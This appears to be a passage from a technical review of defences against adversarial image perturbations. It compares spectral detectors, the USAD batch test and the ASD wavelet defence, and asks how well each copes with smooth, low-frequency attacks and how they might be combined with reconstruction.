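Early detectors looked for unusual fine detail. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, note that low-frequency attacks made such detectors unreliable. Their own detector multiplies the image by wave-like functions called Krawtchouk polynomials and adds up the results:

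$$c_{n,m}=\sum_{i,j}\bar K_n(i;P_x)\,\bar K_m(j;P_y)\,x_{i,j}.$$

The orders $n$ and $m$ set how often the functions cross zero, and so their frequency. The parameters $P_x$ and $P_y$ set where the crossings lie, so the coefficients also contain information about position. The detector combines many coefficients into a list of features. A support vector machine, a simple classifier trained on clean and attacked images, then uses these features to label the image as clean or adversarial.

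The design assumes that natural images and perturbations have different spectra. Wang and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that typical attacks have no term that controls the perturbation's frequencies. A low-frequency attack does have such a term, so the justification doesn't apply to it.

A simpler detector shows how much harder smooth perturbations are to find. It divides the square of each cosine coefficient $V_{p,q}$ by its usual variance $S_{p,q}$ in photographs and adds up the results:

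$$T=\sum_{p,q}\frac{V_{p,q}^2}{S_{p,q}} .$$

In the earlier Gaussian model of a 224-pixel picture, a perturbation that changes every value in one colour channel by 4/255 and spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies raises $T$ by about 4.5 standard deviations. A perturbation with the same energy in the 28-by-28 low-frequency block raises $T$ by about half a standard deviation, even if the detector examines only that block, because natural variation in lighting and layout hides most of the change.

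An attacker who knows which coefficients a detector uses can add a penalty that keeps the perturbation out of them. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by using a secret key to choose the frequencies and positions. They assume the attacker knows that a detector exists but little else about it, so this isn't a full white-box setting. A secret key may also help less against smooth perturbations, because they are hard to distinguish from natural variation whichever low-frequency coefficients the key selects.

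### Testing a batch of images

Statistical detectors compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, measure the images' features just before the classifier's final layer. One part of their score compares how widely the features spread in the two sets. The spread of a set is

$$\mathbb E\big[k(\phi(x),\phi(x))\big]-\mathbb E\big[k(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\big],$$

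where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector, $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the set, and $k$ measures similarity. The second part adds Gaussian noise to the images and compares how the features respond, since adversarial images often lie close to a decision boundary.

To set the threshold, USAD repeatedly pools the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates the score. If the defender accepts false alarms on 5% of clean batches, the threshold is the value that 95% of these scores fall below.

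At a perturbation size of 4/255, USAD detected nearly every attacked batch, even with only ten images in each, and beat earlier statistical tests by at least 24.8%. Zhou and colleagues also tested batches in which only 20% of the images were adversarial. They describe standard attacks, such as PGD and AutoAttack, with no restriction on frequency.

A test that compares the classifier's features on a batch of images with those on a reference set has a better chance of detecting smooth perturbations than a spectral detector, because it doesn't need the perturbation to look unusual in the pixels. A smooth perturbation that changes the classifier's answer must usually change its features too. However, the test detects any difference from the reference set, so a harmless change in the weather or the camera could also trigger it. It also flags the whole batch without identifying the attacked image.

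Zhou and colleagues report that USAD withstands an adaptive attack. An attacker could also hide a few adversarial images among many clean ones, which would be harder for the test to detect as the adversarial share fell.

### Large patches and textures

Visible patches and printed clothing can fool systems that detect people in pictures. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes ASD, a defence that uses a wavelet transform to find these patterns. ASD blurs any region whose detail exceeds a threshold at any scale, then passes the picture to an adversarially trained person detector. Against attacks designed for the defence, the combination improved average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, by 21.73% over earlier defences.

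It is unclear whether this success extends to low frequencies. The patches had stronger detail than ordinary image regions at the five finest scales, but at the sixth, this measure couldn't distinguish one of the two attack types from ordinary regions. Slow changes would appear at that scale, which compares neighbouring areas 32 pixels wide. Even if ASD flagged a smooth pattern, blurring would remove little of it. Zhang and colleagues leave weak perturbations to the adversarially trained model, so protection against faint, smooth ones depends mostly on that model's training.

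### Combining these methods with reconstruction

The simplest combination puts a reconstruction step $g$ in front of a classifier trained on low-frequency attacks:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\;\delta\in B}L\big(f_\theta(g(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

The reconstruction would remove fine noise, and the classifier would learn to tolerate the smooth perturbations that remain. Running a diffusion purifier for every training attack would take a great deal of computation. If the gain is close to 1 throughout $B$, the defender can approximate this with less computation by rebuilding the clean image once and adding the smooth perturbation afterwards. An attacker could then turn to middle frequencies, which the purifier only partly removes, so $B$ would have to include those too. The defender could also train the purifier on attacks, as in AToP, a method that Amerehi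 and Healy cite.

A spectral detector should examine the original image, because reconstruction removes the fine noise it detects. A test based on the classifier's features can run after reconstruction, because a smooth perturbation that survives may still affect those features. The reference images must go through the same reconstruction, or every batch would look unusual. A defender could save computing time by purifying only the batches that the test flags, but any attack the test missed would reach the classifier unpurified.

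Neither the winning denoiser of the 2017 competition nor DiffPure gave useful protection against smooth attacks when placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier. But both classifiers had ordinary adversarial training, and no published experiment appears to have combined a reconstruction step with a classifier trained on low-frequency attacks.
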